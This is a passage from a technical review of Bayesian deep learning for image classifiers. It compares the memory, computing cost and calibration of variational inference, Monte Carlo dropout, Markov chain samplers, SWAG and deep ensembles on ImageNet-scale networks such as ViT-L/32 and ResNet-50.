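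*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) used IVON on a pretrained ViT-Base for CIFAR-10 and measured about 208 milliseconds per image for prediction by sampling. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) used IVON to train models that answer questions about images. One reason it gives for choosing IVON over the Laplace approximation is that IVON's curvature estimate is ready when training ends, whereas Laplace needs another pass over the data.

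These experiments support using IVON to adapt a pretrained transformer with little extra computation during training. They do not show that a vision transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet with IVON would match one trained with AdamW, the standard variant of Adam for transformers. IVON's memory use and computing time would not prevent that experiment, but it is unclear how accurate the network would be and whether nearly uniform variances would offer any benefit over using its mean weights alone.

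## Measured GPU memory when a 305-million-weight vision transformer is made Bayesian

The memory figures given so far for variational training come from counting stored numbers, but two studies measured GPU memory while training Bayesian versions of ViT-L/32 and of ResNet-101, a convolutional network with about 43 million weights. Kim and Hospedales (2023) used BayesDLL, a PyTorch library that offers variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, a Markov chain method and a diagonal Laplace approximation. Kim's February 2026 paper, *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, adds a variational method that reportedly needs only 10% more memory than ordinary training, although that figure is inconsistent with what the method has to store.

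### A prior centred on pretrained weights

Both studies fine-tune downloaded networks on small datasets, such as Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog) and Flowers (102 species), which have too few images for training from scratch. When Kim and Hospedales trained an ordinary, non-Bayesian ViT-L/32 on Flowers, its test error was 73.5% starting from random weights and 14.2% starting from ImageNet weights. For ResNet-101, the errors were 94.6% and 11.8%. Random guessing would give 99%.

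A Bayesian method can use the downloaded weights as the centre of its prior. The KL term of the ELBO contains the following sum over the weights:

½ · Σᵢ (mᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)² / σ₀²

Here mᵢ is the posterior mean of weight i, θ̄ᵢ is its prior mean and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior. Suppose σ₀ is 0.01, a value BayesDLL gives as an example, and a pretrained weight equals 0.05. The penalty for keeping the weight at 0.05 is 12.5 if the prior is centred on zero and 0 if it is centred on 0.05. With the prior centred on 0.05, the penalty is still only 0.02 if fine-tuning moves the weight to 0.052 (our arithmetic).

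The part of the KL term that depends on the widths remains, and it outweighs the data even more than on ImageNet. With posteriors half as wide as the prior, it is 97 million for ViT-L/32, while the roughly 1,840 training images of Pets can lower the loss by at most about 6,600 (our arithmetic). Both studies therefore weaken the KL term. BayesDLL multiplies it by a factor such as 0.1 or 0.001. Kim's paper divides the training loss by 10⁻⁶, so each image counts a million times if the loss is a sum over images, or about 540 times on Pets if it is an average. Either change makes the posterior much narrower.

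ImageNet affects these experiments only through the prior's centre. The memory needed per training step hardly depends on the number of training images, so the memory measurements also apply to training on ImageNet, but the calibration results may not.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off each input of a layer with probability p at every training step, so that the network cannot rely on any single input. It is normally used only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also uses it for prediction, so each run on the same image switches off a different random set of inputs.

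Dropout switches off inputs at random, which has the same effect as setting all their weights to zero. Each random choice of inputs is therefore one sample from a distribution over weights, and training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises the ELBO for that distribution. Dropout trains one number per weight, so it uses about as much memory as ordinary training.

The drawback is that the user sets the spread by choosing p. If p is 0.1, a weight with trained value m is zero a tenth of the time, and its standard deviation is 0.3 · |m| (our arithmetic, ignoring the usual rescaling of the remaining inputs). This ratio is the same whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data.

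BayesDLL uses a dropout variant that works on any network without changes to the network's code. It drops individual weights instead of inputs, and a dropped weight returns to its pretrained value instead of zero. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.34. With p = 0.1, the weight is 0.34 nine times out of ten and 0.30 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.012, compared with 0.10 if the dropped weight became zero. A weight that fine-tuning leaves unchanged has no uncertainty (our arithmetic). All images in a batch share one random set of dropped weights, because separate sets would require a copy of the weights for each image. Ordinary dropout can drop different inputs for each image with almost no extra memory.

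### Score matching and the second derivative

Kim's variational method compares scores instead of using the ELBO. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log probability with respect to the weights. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², the score at θ is (m − θ)/σ². With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score at 0.6 is −10, which points back towards the mean.

The posterior's score is computable even though the posterior is not. Taking the gradient removes p(D), which does not depend on the weights, and leaves the gradients of the log prior and of the training loss. If two distributions have the same score everywhere, they are the same distribution. An obvious objective is therefore

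E_q ‖∇ log q(θ) − ∇ log p(θ | D)‖²

where the average runs over weights drawn from q. Older methods write each draw as θ = m + σ · ε and differentiate this expression with respect to m and σ. But the posterior's score already contains the gradient of the network's loss, so they have to differentiate that gradient again.

Differentiating twice takes more memory than computing one gradient because the computer must store intermediate results from the backward pass as well as the forward pass. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, differentiating twice took two to three times as long as one gradient in JAX, and four to five times as long for a vision transformer in PyTorch. The benchmark ran on a 40 GB GPU and used images only 96 pixels wide for the transformer, to limit out-of-memory errors.

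In theory, these older methods need not have run out of memory as they did in the tests Kim's paper reports. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) gives an upper limit on the memory for such a product of twice that of an ordinary gradient, a smaller increase than Kim measured for standard variational inference. The failures probably depended partly on the software. On three-dimensional test problems, where memory was no concern, one of the older methods was as accurate as Kim's.

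### Two methods that failed numerically

Two more recent methods avoid the second derivative by drawing their samples from the previous approximation, which stays fixed during the update. *Variational Inference with Gaussian Score Matching* (Modi, Yao and colleagues, 2023) draws a set of weights, computes the posterior's score there, and moves to the nearest Gaussian with the same score at that point. *Batch and match* (Cai, Modi and colleagues, 2024) uses several samples at once and penalizes moving far from the previous Gaussian. Both have exact formulas for the new mean and covariance, so they need no gradient descent.

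In their original form, both methods store a full covariance matrix, which is far too large for ViT-L/32. But Kim reports numerical explosion rather than a lack of memory, so the experiments presumably used a reduced version. Both methods also failed numerically on a small MNIST network and on a 30-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, which are too small for memory to be the cause.

On neural networks, one likely cause is noise. The formulas assume exact scores, but a network's score normally comes from a small batch of images. In one dimension, with many samples and almost no penalty for moving, batch and match sets the new variance to

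√(variance of the sampled weights / variance of their scores)

The method counts batch noise as curvature, which makes the Gaussian too narrow. Suppose the true posterior has variance 1. With exact scores, the formula gives 1 after a single update. If batch noise adds 10 to the variance of the scores, repeated updates settle at a variance of 0.10. If it adds 100, they settle at 0.01 (our derivation).

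A Gaussian that has become too narrow is hard to widen. Batch and match weights each mismatch between scores by the current covariance, so it gives little weight to errors in directions where the variance is tiny. In Kim's tests it had trouble converging from such a starting point. Modi, Yao and colleagues had noted that their own method could collapse to a single point, although they never saw this in their experiments.

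Modi, Cai and Saul (2024), in *Batch, match, and patch*, reduced the memory by storing the covariance as a diagonal plus a low-rank matrix. We calculate that, with their usual settings of rank 32 and 32 samples, storing the Gaussian for ViT-L/32 would still take about 41 GB, and each update about 120 GB. They tested the method on problems with up to 8,192 dimensions and left Bayesian neural networks for future work.

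### An objective with fixed samples

Kim's method also draws its samples from the previous approximation qₜ, but replaces the exact formulas with gradient descent. At each iteration it minimises

E over θ from qₜ of [ ‖∇ log q(θ) − ŝ(θ)‖² + αₜ ‖∇ log q(θ) − ∇ log qₜ(θ)‖² ]

where ŝ is the posterior's score estimated from one batch. One iteration works as follows:

1. It draws a set of weights θ from qₜ.
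2. It runs the network forwards and backwards once at θ to compute ŝ.
3. It takes two gradient steps on the means and widths of q, treating θ and ŝ as constants.
4. It replaces qₜ with the new q.

The third step uses only the formula for a Gaussian, not the network, so nothing has to be differentiated twice. Batch noise also does less harm than in batch and match. With plain squared distances, noise in ŝ adds a constant to the objective on average, which does not change which q is best. Batch and match weights the distance by q's covariance, so the added amount grows with the width of q, and narrowing q lowers the objective.

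The second term in the objective keeps q close to its previous value. Its weight αₜ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so later batches change q less. When Kim removed this term on a test problem with five Gaussian peaks, the final divergence from the true distribution rose from 0.015 to 0.451. The paper argues only informally that the method converges. The argument assumes that every minimisation is perfect and that q can take any shape, neither of which holds for a diagonal Gaussian over a network's weights.

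### The memory measurements

Kim measured memory and time per training step on an Nvidia V100 GPU with batches of 16 Pets images. ADVI (automatic differentiation variational inference) is standard mean-field variational inference.

| | ResNet-101, memory | ResNet-101, time | ViT-L/32, memory | ViT-L/32, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.30 GB | 0.13 s | 2.09 GB | 0.20 s |
| ADVI | 0.96 GB | 0.25 s | 6.85 GB | 0.30 s |
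| Kim's method | 0.33 GB | 0.33 s | 2.30 GB | 0.43 s |

ADVI used 3.3 times as much memory as ordinary training on the transformer and 3.2 times as much on ResNet-101. Kim and Hospedales reported in 2023 that the Bayesian methods in their library used at most twice the resources of ordinary training.

The two results may differ because of the software. Plain gradient descent stores two numbers per weight, the weight and its gradient. Variational training needs at least twice as many (the mean, the width, the sampled weight and its gradient). BayesDLL can stay close to this minimum because it computes the gradients for the means and widths from explicit formulas. ADVI's 6.85 GB is 5.6 numbers per weight (our arithmetic). Automatic differentiation through the sampling step keeps additional copies, which may account for the excess over four.

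The absolute values in the table are too low. The weights of ViT-L/32 and their gradients alone take 2.4 GB, more than the 2.09 GB measured for ordinary training. The measurements also seem to leave out the layers' intermediate results. In ResNet-101, intermediate results take over 1 GB for 16 images of 224 pixels, but the table lists only 0.30 GB in total. Memory per weight is also nearly the same for both networks (about 7 bytes for ordinary training and 22 for ADVI, by our arithmetic), although their intermediate results differ greatly in size.

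Intermediate results use similar memory in every method, so including them would bring the ratios closer to one. Adding 2.7 GB to each row would lower ADVI's ratio on the transformer from 3.3 to 2. The factor of three is therefore a fair estimate for memory that grows with the number of weights, but too high for total memory when batches are large.

The figure for Kim's method is harder to accept, even as a ratio. The method must store the means and widths of both the old and the new approximation. These four numbers per weight take 4.9 GB for ViT-L/32 (our arithmetic), so the reported 2.30 GB cannot include them all. Some may have been in main memory, or the measurement may cover only part of each step. The method avoids storing copies for the sampling step while the network is running, but the table does not show how much total memory this saves.

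The timings raise a similar problem. Kim's appendix gives 0.43 seconds for a step with five weight samples and 0.10 seconds for a step with one. The vision experiments supposedly used one sample. Such a step includes a full forward and backward run, so it should take at least as long as an ordinary training step, but 0.10 seconds is half the time the table gives for one. The two sets of timings therefore cannot have been measured under the same conditions.

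### What the extra memory bought

The table below gives Kim's results for ViT-L/32, averaged over five runs. The Bayesian methods averaged predictions over five weight samples.

| | Error, ordinary | Error, Kim's method | NLL, ADVI | NLL, Monte Carlo dropout | NLL, Laplace | NLL, Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.252 | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.247 |
| Flowers | 12.5% | 12.0% | 0.512 | 0.557 | 0.648 | 0.493 |
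| Aircraft | 54.3% | 52.3% | 2.075 | 2.040 | 2.096 | 2.053 |
| Textures | 34.1% | 32.5% | 1.219 | 1.234 | 1.334 | 1.194 |

Kim's method had a lower NLL than ADVI on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on Pets and textures. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs far less memory than ADVI, did best on aircraft. The paper gives no NLL or ECE for the ordinary fine-tuned network, so it is unclear whether any of these methods improved calibration.

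BayesDLL's results include the ordinary network for comparison. On Pets, variational inference with five samples lowered the ECE of ViT-L/32 from 0.04 to 0.03 and its NLL from 0.267 to 0.260. Using the mean weights alone gave a slightly lower NLL of 0.257. For ResNet-101, ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.11 and NLL from 0.337 to 0.310.

These ECE values are not comparable with those elsewhere. The printed formula is

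(1/J) · Σⱼ nⱼ / (n · C) · |accⱼ − confⱼ|

and it groups the probabilities of all C classes, whereas the standard version uses only the highest probability for each image. On Pets, 36 of the 37 probabilities for a typical image are close to zero and nearly correct, which dilutes the errors. A network with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy has a standard ECE of 0.10, but the sum in this formula comes to only 0.0054, before the further division by the number of groups J (our arithmetic).

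Kim's paper gives the same formula, and its results show that the reported values are percentages. Even without the division by J, the formula cannot exceed 2/C, which is 0.043 for the 47 texture classes, but one entry for textures is 0.75. BayesDLL's tables label the values as percentages. Even 0.75% is too high if the software divided by the 20 groups in BayesDLL's example code, so it probably skipped that division. If so, the improvement on Pets corresponds to a standard ECE falling from about 0.007 to 0.006, and even that drop is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

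BayesDLL's Laplace approximation kept its accuracy when it predicted with the mean weights, but accuracy dropped sharply when Kim and Hospedales averaged over sampled weights. They suspected a numerical problem in their diagonal curvature estimate. The cause may equally be underfitting, which other researchers have found with diagonal Laplace approximations. In Kim's later experiments the Laplace approximation worked, but it had the highest NLL of the Bayesian methods on all four datasets with ViT-L/32. Kim and Hospedales left Kronecker factors out of the library because they expected them to add too much computation on vision transformers. But by our arithmetic, storing the factors for ViT-L/32 would take about 4.6 GB, less memory than Kim measured for ADVI.

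## Markov chain sampling and SWAG on ImageNet: many epochs and many stored copies

Laplace approximations and variational inference fix the shape of the posterior in advance, nearly always as a Gaussian. Markov chain methods assume no shape, because they collect snapshots of the weights while noisy training steps move them through the posterior. Each step takes about as much time and memory as an ordinary training step, but the methods need many steps and many saved copies of the weights, which is a problem on ImageNet. SWAG shortens the run by fitting a Gaussian to weights from brief extra training, but it also stores many copies.

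### Training steps with added noise

Langevin dynamics originally described a particle that drifts downhill while random collisions jostle it. For a network, the particle's position is the set of weights θ, and the height of the ground is the loss L(θ) from the Laplace approximation, which is minus the log posterior up to a constant. One step of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is

θ ← θ − ε · g(θ) + √(2ε) · ξ

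Here ε is the step size and ξ contains a new standard Gaussian draw for every weight. The vector g(θ) estimates the gradient of L from one batch, with the batch's summed gradient multiplied by N/B to approximate the sum over the whole training set. Without the last term, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with learning rate εN. The gradient moves the weights towards low loss, while the noise keeps them from settling there. If the steps are small enough, the weights eventually spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

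The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. At a learning rate of 0.1, the noise added to each weight per step has a standard deviation of 0.0004 on ImageNet, compared with 0.014 on a dataset of 1,000 images (our arithmetic).

The one-weight cat classifier from the discussion of the Laplace approximation shows the effect of the step size. Its posterior variance is 1/16, or 0.063. With exact gradients, the variance of the sampled weight settles at 0.063 when ε = 0.001, but at 0.104 when ε = 0.05, because the steps are too large. Estimating the gradient from ten of the 100 images at a time adds noise, which raises the two variances to 0.068 and 0.52 (our arithmetic, treating the loss as quadratic). Older Markov chain methods remove such errors with an accept-or-reject test after each move, but the test requires computing the loss on the full training set. SGLD skips the test and relies on small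 steps.

Small steps make successive weights nearly identical. At ε = 0.001, the cat classifier needs about 60 steps before its weight is largely independent of its starting value. A second weight with a hundredth of the curvature would need over 6,000 steps. Raising ε to speed up the second weight doesn't work, because the chain diverges once ε exceeds 2 divided by the steepest curvature (our arithmetic). Deep networks have both steep and almost flat directions, so a chain has to run far longer than ordinary training.

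Each sampling step, by contrast, adds almost no memory or computing time to a step of ordinary training. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, show that the simplest sampler with momentum becomes standard gradient descent with momentum when the noise is set to zero. For each parameter, the sampler stores the weight, its gradient and a momentum value, which takes 1.0 GB in total for ViT-B/16 (our arithmetic), and it draws one random number per step.

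### The 2019 run on ImageNet

Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 this way and believed they were the first to make a Markov chain method work on ImageNet. Their sampler, ATMC (adaptive thermostat Monte Carlo), addresses the batch noise in the cat example. It keeps one extra number per weight, which rises when the weight moves faster than it should. As this number rises, ATMC adds less artificial noise, and once the batch noise alone is too strong, it adds none and increases the friction instead. ATMC stores four numbers per weight, as many as Adam: the weight, its gradient, its momentum and the extra number. The correction assumes that the batch noise is constant and independent between weights. Heek and Kalchbrenner did not expect this to hold in practice, so their samples carry some bias.

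The sampler also required removing batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using the other images in the batch. This adds random noise to training, which combined with the sampler's own noise made the network underfit. A different activation function, a careful initialisation and a rescaling of the weights took its place. With ordinary training, the change reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 70.9%.

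The chain ran for 1,000 epochs on a single TPU v3 with batches of 1,024 images. The step size fell towards zero over each 20-epoch cycle, so the chain could make large movements early in the cycle and produce an accurate sample at the end. After 150 epochs, the average included the final weights of every cycle. By our arithmetic, that makes 43 samples, or 4.4 GB. SGNHT in the table is an older thermostat sampler.

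| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without batch normalisation | 70.9% | 1.24 |
| SGD with batch normalisation | 76.2% | 0.947 |
| SGNHT, one sample | 73.1% | 1.15 |
| SGNHT, averaged samples | 76.4% | 0.941 |
| ATMC, one sample | 74.2% | 1.08 |
| ATMC, averaged samples | 77.5% | 0.883 |

A single ATMC sample was two points less accurate than the ordinary network, so the whole gain came from averaging. Heek and Kalchbrenner published calibration plots but no ECE. The plots show less overconfidence than the baseline and almost perfect calibration for predictions with confidence below 0.9.

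The baseline needed 90 epochs, so the same 1,000 epochs would be enough to train about eleven ordinary networks. The same number of hours would train only about nine, because batch normalisation made the baseline's epochs about 20% slower (our arithmetic). The chain matched the baseline's accuracy after 240 epochs, when it had five samples.

Heek and Kalchbrenner did not compare the chain with separately trained networks. But in the *Sampling-based inference* experiments, the ensemble of five ResNet-50s improved NLL by nearly twice as much as the chain did. Five networks take 450 epochs at 90 epochs each. The two groups trained their networks differently, but it's hard to justify the long chain on computing time alone.

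### The price of near-exact samples

The ImageNet run could not show how close its samples were to the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC gives the weights a random push, simulates how they slide over the loss surface, and accepts or rejects the point they reach. With enough iterations, its samples follow the true posterior. Every step of the simulation uses the gradient over the whole training set.

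Izmailov and colleagues ran a 20-layer ResNet on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, spread over 512 TPU v3 devices. They set the length of each slide from the width of the prior, which came to 70,248 steps per sample. Longer steps would have needed less computation, but in a test with steps five times as long, the average acceptance rate fell from 72% to 46%. They ran three chains of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. On ImageNet, one sample with that many steps would take as much computation as about 780 ordinary 90-epoch training runs (our arithmetic). Izmailov and colleagues present the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for practical use.

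The HMC samples beat an ensemble of 50 networks on accuracy and NLL for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They were also slightly better at recognising CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853. On corrupted images, HMC did worst of all the methods compared, and under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network was better. Among the methods that need less computation, ensembles reproduced HMC's predictions about as closely as SGLD did and more closely than mean-field variational inference. Because the more faithful posterior gave worse predictions on corrupted images, there is a weaker case for spending even a small part of HMC's computing time on ImageNet.

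Samplers also often target a narrower distribution than the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues raised the posterior to the power 1/T, which in the Langevin update means multiplying the noise by √T, and found that the Bayesian posterior, T = 1, predicted worse than ordinary training. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and was still better at T = 0.0001. Mohan and Scaife later found this cold posterior effect with IVON too. The effect is a problem for Bayesian methods because setting T below 1 amounts to counting every training image 1/T times. Heek and Kalchbrenner used T = 1/5 on ImageNet because they counted each image five times to allow for random crops and flips, much as Osawa and colleagues did for VOGN. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to such augmentation and saw none without it. Duffield and colleagues found a strong effect in a text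 classifier with diagonal Gaussian posteriors but only a very mild one with Markov chain samples, so crude approximations are probably part of the cause too.

### Short chains and parallel chains

A chain can be much shorter if it starts from a trained network. In *URSABench*, Vadera, Li and colleagues (2022) started several samplers from a downloaded ResNet-50 and collected six samples with each. From the reported training times, we calculate that the plain versions took 11 extra epochs and the cyclical one took 21. SGHMC in the table is stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is SGLD with momentum.

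| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | NLL | Extra training, four Titan X GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded network | 76.0% | 0.962 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.0% | 0.951 | 3.0 hours |
| SGLD | 76.8% | 0.927 | 6.6 hours |
| SGHMC | 76.8% | 0.920 | 6.7 hours |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 77.1% | 0.910 | 12.9 hours |

Cyclical SGHMC improved NLL by 0.052, most of the gain that Heek and Kalchbrenner got over their baseline in 1,000 epochs. The times don't include training the original network or searching for good settings. Six copies take 0.6 GB, and all six fitted on a Jetson TX2, a small board with 8 GB of memory shared between processor and GPU. Prediction with all six took 85 milliseconds there, compared with 14 for one network.

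Six snapshots taken within a few epochs of one solution can't represent the whole posterior. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that researchers should accept this limit for large networks and judge samplers by how well they explore the region around one solution. Its benchmark uses deep linear networks, for which a measure of the local volume can be calculated exactly. The samplers recovered meaningful local information, although no theory guarantees that they cover the whole posterior.

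Duffield and colleagues instead run several chains at once from different starting points. One long chain has to run in sequence, so extra machines don't shorten its running time. With parallel chains, one can keep only the last weights of each. The result is almost a deep ensemble, except that noise is added to the training steps. This noise is tiny when the training set is large, so ordinary ensembles already come close to this method.

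Duffield and colleagues tried the method on 218 million weights of the language model Llama 3, a size between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. Ten chains produce 8.7 GB of samples (our arithmetic). The task was to tell English statements, which resembled the training text, from the same statements in Samoan. Epistemic uncertainty from the ten chains scored an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.80 for the total uncertainty of a single fine-tuned model. The chains' loss on the English statements was slightly worse, at 4.4 against 4.2. A single long chain did not improve epistemic uncertainty, and Duffield and colleagues suspect that it stayed near one solution. The short ImageNet chains may have the same problem.

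Newer samplers try to fix particular weaknesses. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) addresses sensitivity to batch size by changing how noise enters the update. In regression and classification tests, its sampler stayed stable in settings where SGLD failed, including some with occasional very large gradient noise. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) uses SGHMC steps inside sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of weight settings from the prior to the posterior. Both methods still require storing every sampled network and running it at prediction time.

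### SWAG: a Gaussian fitted to training snapshots

Ordinary training already contains random noise, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights never settle and keep moving around a low region of the loss. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use this movement as a substitute for a Markov chain. SWAG works as follows:

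1. It takes a trained network and continues with gradient descent at a constant learning rate.
2. At regular intervals it updates two running averages for every weight, one of the weight and one of its square.
3. It subtracts the running average from the current weights and saves the difference, keeping the latest K = 20 of these deviations.
4. At the end, it uses the averaged weights as the centre of a Gaussian.

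The average alone is an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWAG adds the covariance

Σ = ½ · (Σ_diag + D Dᵀ / (K − 1))

where Σ_diag holds the variance of each weight and the columns of D are the 20 deviations. Drawing a sample never requires the full matrix. The computer adds to the average a random multiple of each deviation and some independent noise for each weight.

The deviations preserve correlations that a diagonal Gaussian would lose. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 0.04 across the snapshots, but their sum never changes. A diagonal Gaussian gives the sum a variance of 0.08. SWAG gives 0.04, because half of its covariance still comes from the diagonal part (our arithmetic). SWAG therefore reduces but does not remove the flaw that makes diagonal posteriors underfit.

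In theory, the snapshots follow the posterior at a particular learning rate. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions fail for deep networks. The rate it recommends was about ten times too large to use, and a trained network's loss still curved downwards in some directions, although the theory requires it to curve upwards in all of them. In practice, the learning rate sets the width of the Gaussian, and they suggest choosing it on held-out data. They also expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most directions, because the 20 deviations span only a small part of weight space. Within that part, the width of the Gaussian matched the width of the loss well.

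### Storing 22 copies

SWAG stores the average of the weights, the average of their squares and 20 deviations from the average, which together take as much space as 22 copies of the network. The table compares this with the chains described above. We calculated all the figures.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG without deviations | 0.20 GB | 0.69 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Six samples from a chain | 0.61 GB | 2.1 GB | 7.3 GB |
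| SWAG with 20 deviations | 2.3 GB | 7.6 GB | 27 GB |
| 43 samples from a chain | 4.4 GB | 15 GB | 52 GB |

For ViT-L/32, the copies would fill two thirds of a 40 GB GPU before training, but Maddox and colleagues point out that they don't have to be kept on the GPU. During training, the GPU uses them only when it saves a snapshot, which happened four times per epoch on ImageNet. Moving one copy of ViT-B/16 to main memory at 10 GB per second takes 0.035 seconds. To draw a sample, the GPU can load the deviations one at a time and add each to a running total, so it never holds more than about two copies, or 0.7 GB (our arithmetic). SWAG's storage is therefore limited by main memory or disk, and seldom by GPU memory.

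Batch normalisation adds computation for every sampled set of weights. At prediction time, the network uses averages of its internal features collected during training, and these are wrong for newly sampled weights. Maddox and colleagues recompute them for each sample by running 10% of the ImageNet training images through the network, which for 30 samples amounts to three forward passes over the whole training set (our arithmetic). Skipping this step made NLL clearly worse on CIFAR-100.

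Recomputing the batch-normalisation averages for each new image is impractical, so a deployed system has to store the results. It could store 30 sampled networks, which take 3.1 GB for ResNet-50, a third more than the Gaussian. Alternatively, it could store the random seeds and the recomputed averages, about 0.2 MB per sample, and rebuild each network when needed (our arithmetic). Vision transformers normalise each image separately, so they don't need this step.

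### SWAG's results on ImageNet

Maddox and colleagues started from downloaded networks and trained them for ten more epochs, about a ninth of an ordinary 90-epoch run. They averaged the predictions of 30 samples. They also reported results for SWA with temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on 5,000 held-out images.

| | ResNet-152 accuracy | ResNet-152 NLL | ResNet-152 ECE | DenseNet-161 accuracy | DenseNet-161 NLL | DenseNet-161 ECE |
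|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.4% | 0.872 | 0.048 | 77.8% | 0.909 | 0.055 |
| SWA | 78.9% | 0.868 | 0.061 | 78.6% | 0.866 | 0.051 |
| SWAG without deviations | 79.0% | 0.858 | 0.057 | 78.6% | 0.856 | 0.046 |
| SWAG | 79.1% | 0.821 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.830 | 0.020 |
| SWA, temperature-scaled | 78.9% | 0.823 | 0.018 | 78.6% | 0.836 | 0.019 |

SWAG roughly halved the ordinary network's calibration error, and most of the reduction came from the 20 deviations. Without them, ECE on ResNet-152 was higher than the ordinary network's. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from averaging the weights, which needs one stored copy and one forward pass. Scaling the averaged network's outputs with a single temperature matched SWAG's NLL to within 0.006 and gave a slightly lower ECE on both networks. These are single runs, so differences that small mean little.

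SWAG did better when the test images came from a different source. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes, the average ECE was 0.182 for ordinary training, 0.170 for temperature-scaled SWA and 0.120 for SWAG (our averages). Maddox and colleagues also list as an advantage that SWAG needs no held-out images, but this is only partly true if one uses such images to choose the learning rate.

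SWAG can make a network worse when someone other than its developers sets it up. In *URSABench*, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 73.3% and raised its NLL from 0.962 to 1.056. Vadera and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005, five times the one Maddox and colleagues used, which would make the Gaussian much wider. This is a likelier cause than their use of the version without deviations, which lost no accuracy in the table above.

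SWAG's ImageNet results are for convolutional networks trained with plain gradient descent. Maddox and colleagues left Adam to future work, and vision transformers are trained with a variant of it, AdamW. AdamW uses a separate step size for each weight, which changes how the snapshots spread, so the learning rate would have to be chosen again. The storage figures for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 show that SWAG would fit, but not how well calibrated the resulting transformers would be.

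## Deep ensembles and cheaper ensembles of vision transformers

SWAG needs up to 22 times the storage of a single network but describes the region around only one solution. A deep ensemble stores M separately trained networks. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the images in a different order, so they usually reach different solutions. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities, as with samples from a posterior.

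Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 and tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they found that five networks were significantly better than one and that using more than ten added little.

On NLL and the Brier score, the averaged prediction always scores at least as well as the members do on average, and it gains nothing if the members always agree. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the gain in Brier score is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose two members give the right class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives the right class 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08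 is the variance, 0.04 for each class (our arithmetic).

### Time and storage instead of peak memory

The members of a deep ensemble train independently, so one GPU can train them one after another with the same peak memory as for a single network, regardless of the ensemble size M. Several GPUs can also train one member each. At prediction time, a GPU can load and run the members in turn, as with stored posterior samples.

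Computing time and disk space grow with the number of members M. Five ViT-B/16 networks take up 1.7 GB on disk and need 88 billion operations per image (our arithmetic). Loading each member adds little time for a batch of a thousand images, but a system that processes one image at a time would have to keep all the members in GPU memory to avoid reloading them for each image.

### Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian

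Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) make the case for calling deep ensembles Bayesian in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. Ordinary training with weight decay finds a local peak of the posterior, so an ensemble of M networks is a crude approximate posterior with probability 1/M on each of M peaks. Averaging predictions over this approximate posterior gives exactly the ensemble's prediction. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) take the same view in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, but note that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues originally presented ensembles as a competitor to Bayesian methods.

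Deep ensembles weight their members equally, although a true posterior would give some peaks more probability than others. This seems to matter little in practice. Jordahn and colleagues used held-out CIFAR images to fit the weight given to each member, in ensembles whose members were themselves Bayesian, and the best weights were almost exactly equal.

Ensemble members disagree more on unusual images, which people often take as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but each member's predictions are also less confident on such images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared ordinary and unusual images on which the members' predictions were, on average, equally uncertain, and found nearly identical disagreement. On a small problem, exact Bayesian inference still gave higher variance on unusual data after this correction. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, but take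 no side on whether ensembling is approximately Bayesian. Their unusual images showed the same classes as the training data but came from different sources or were corrupted, so the test does not cover images of unknown classes.

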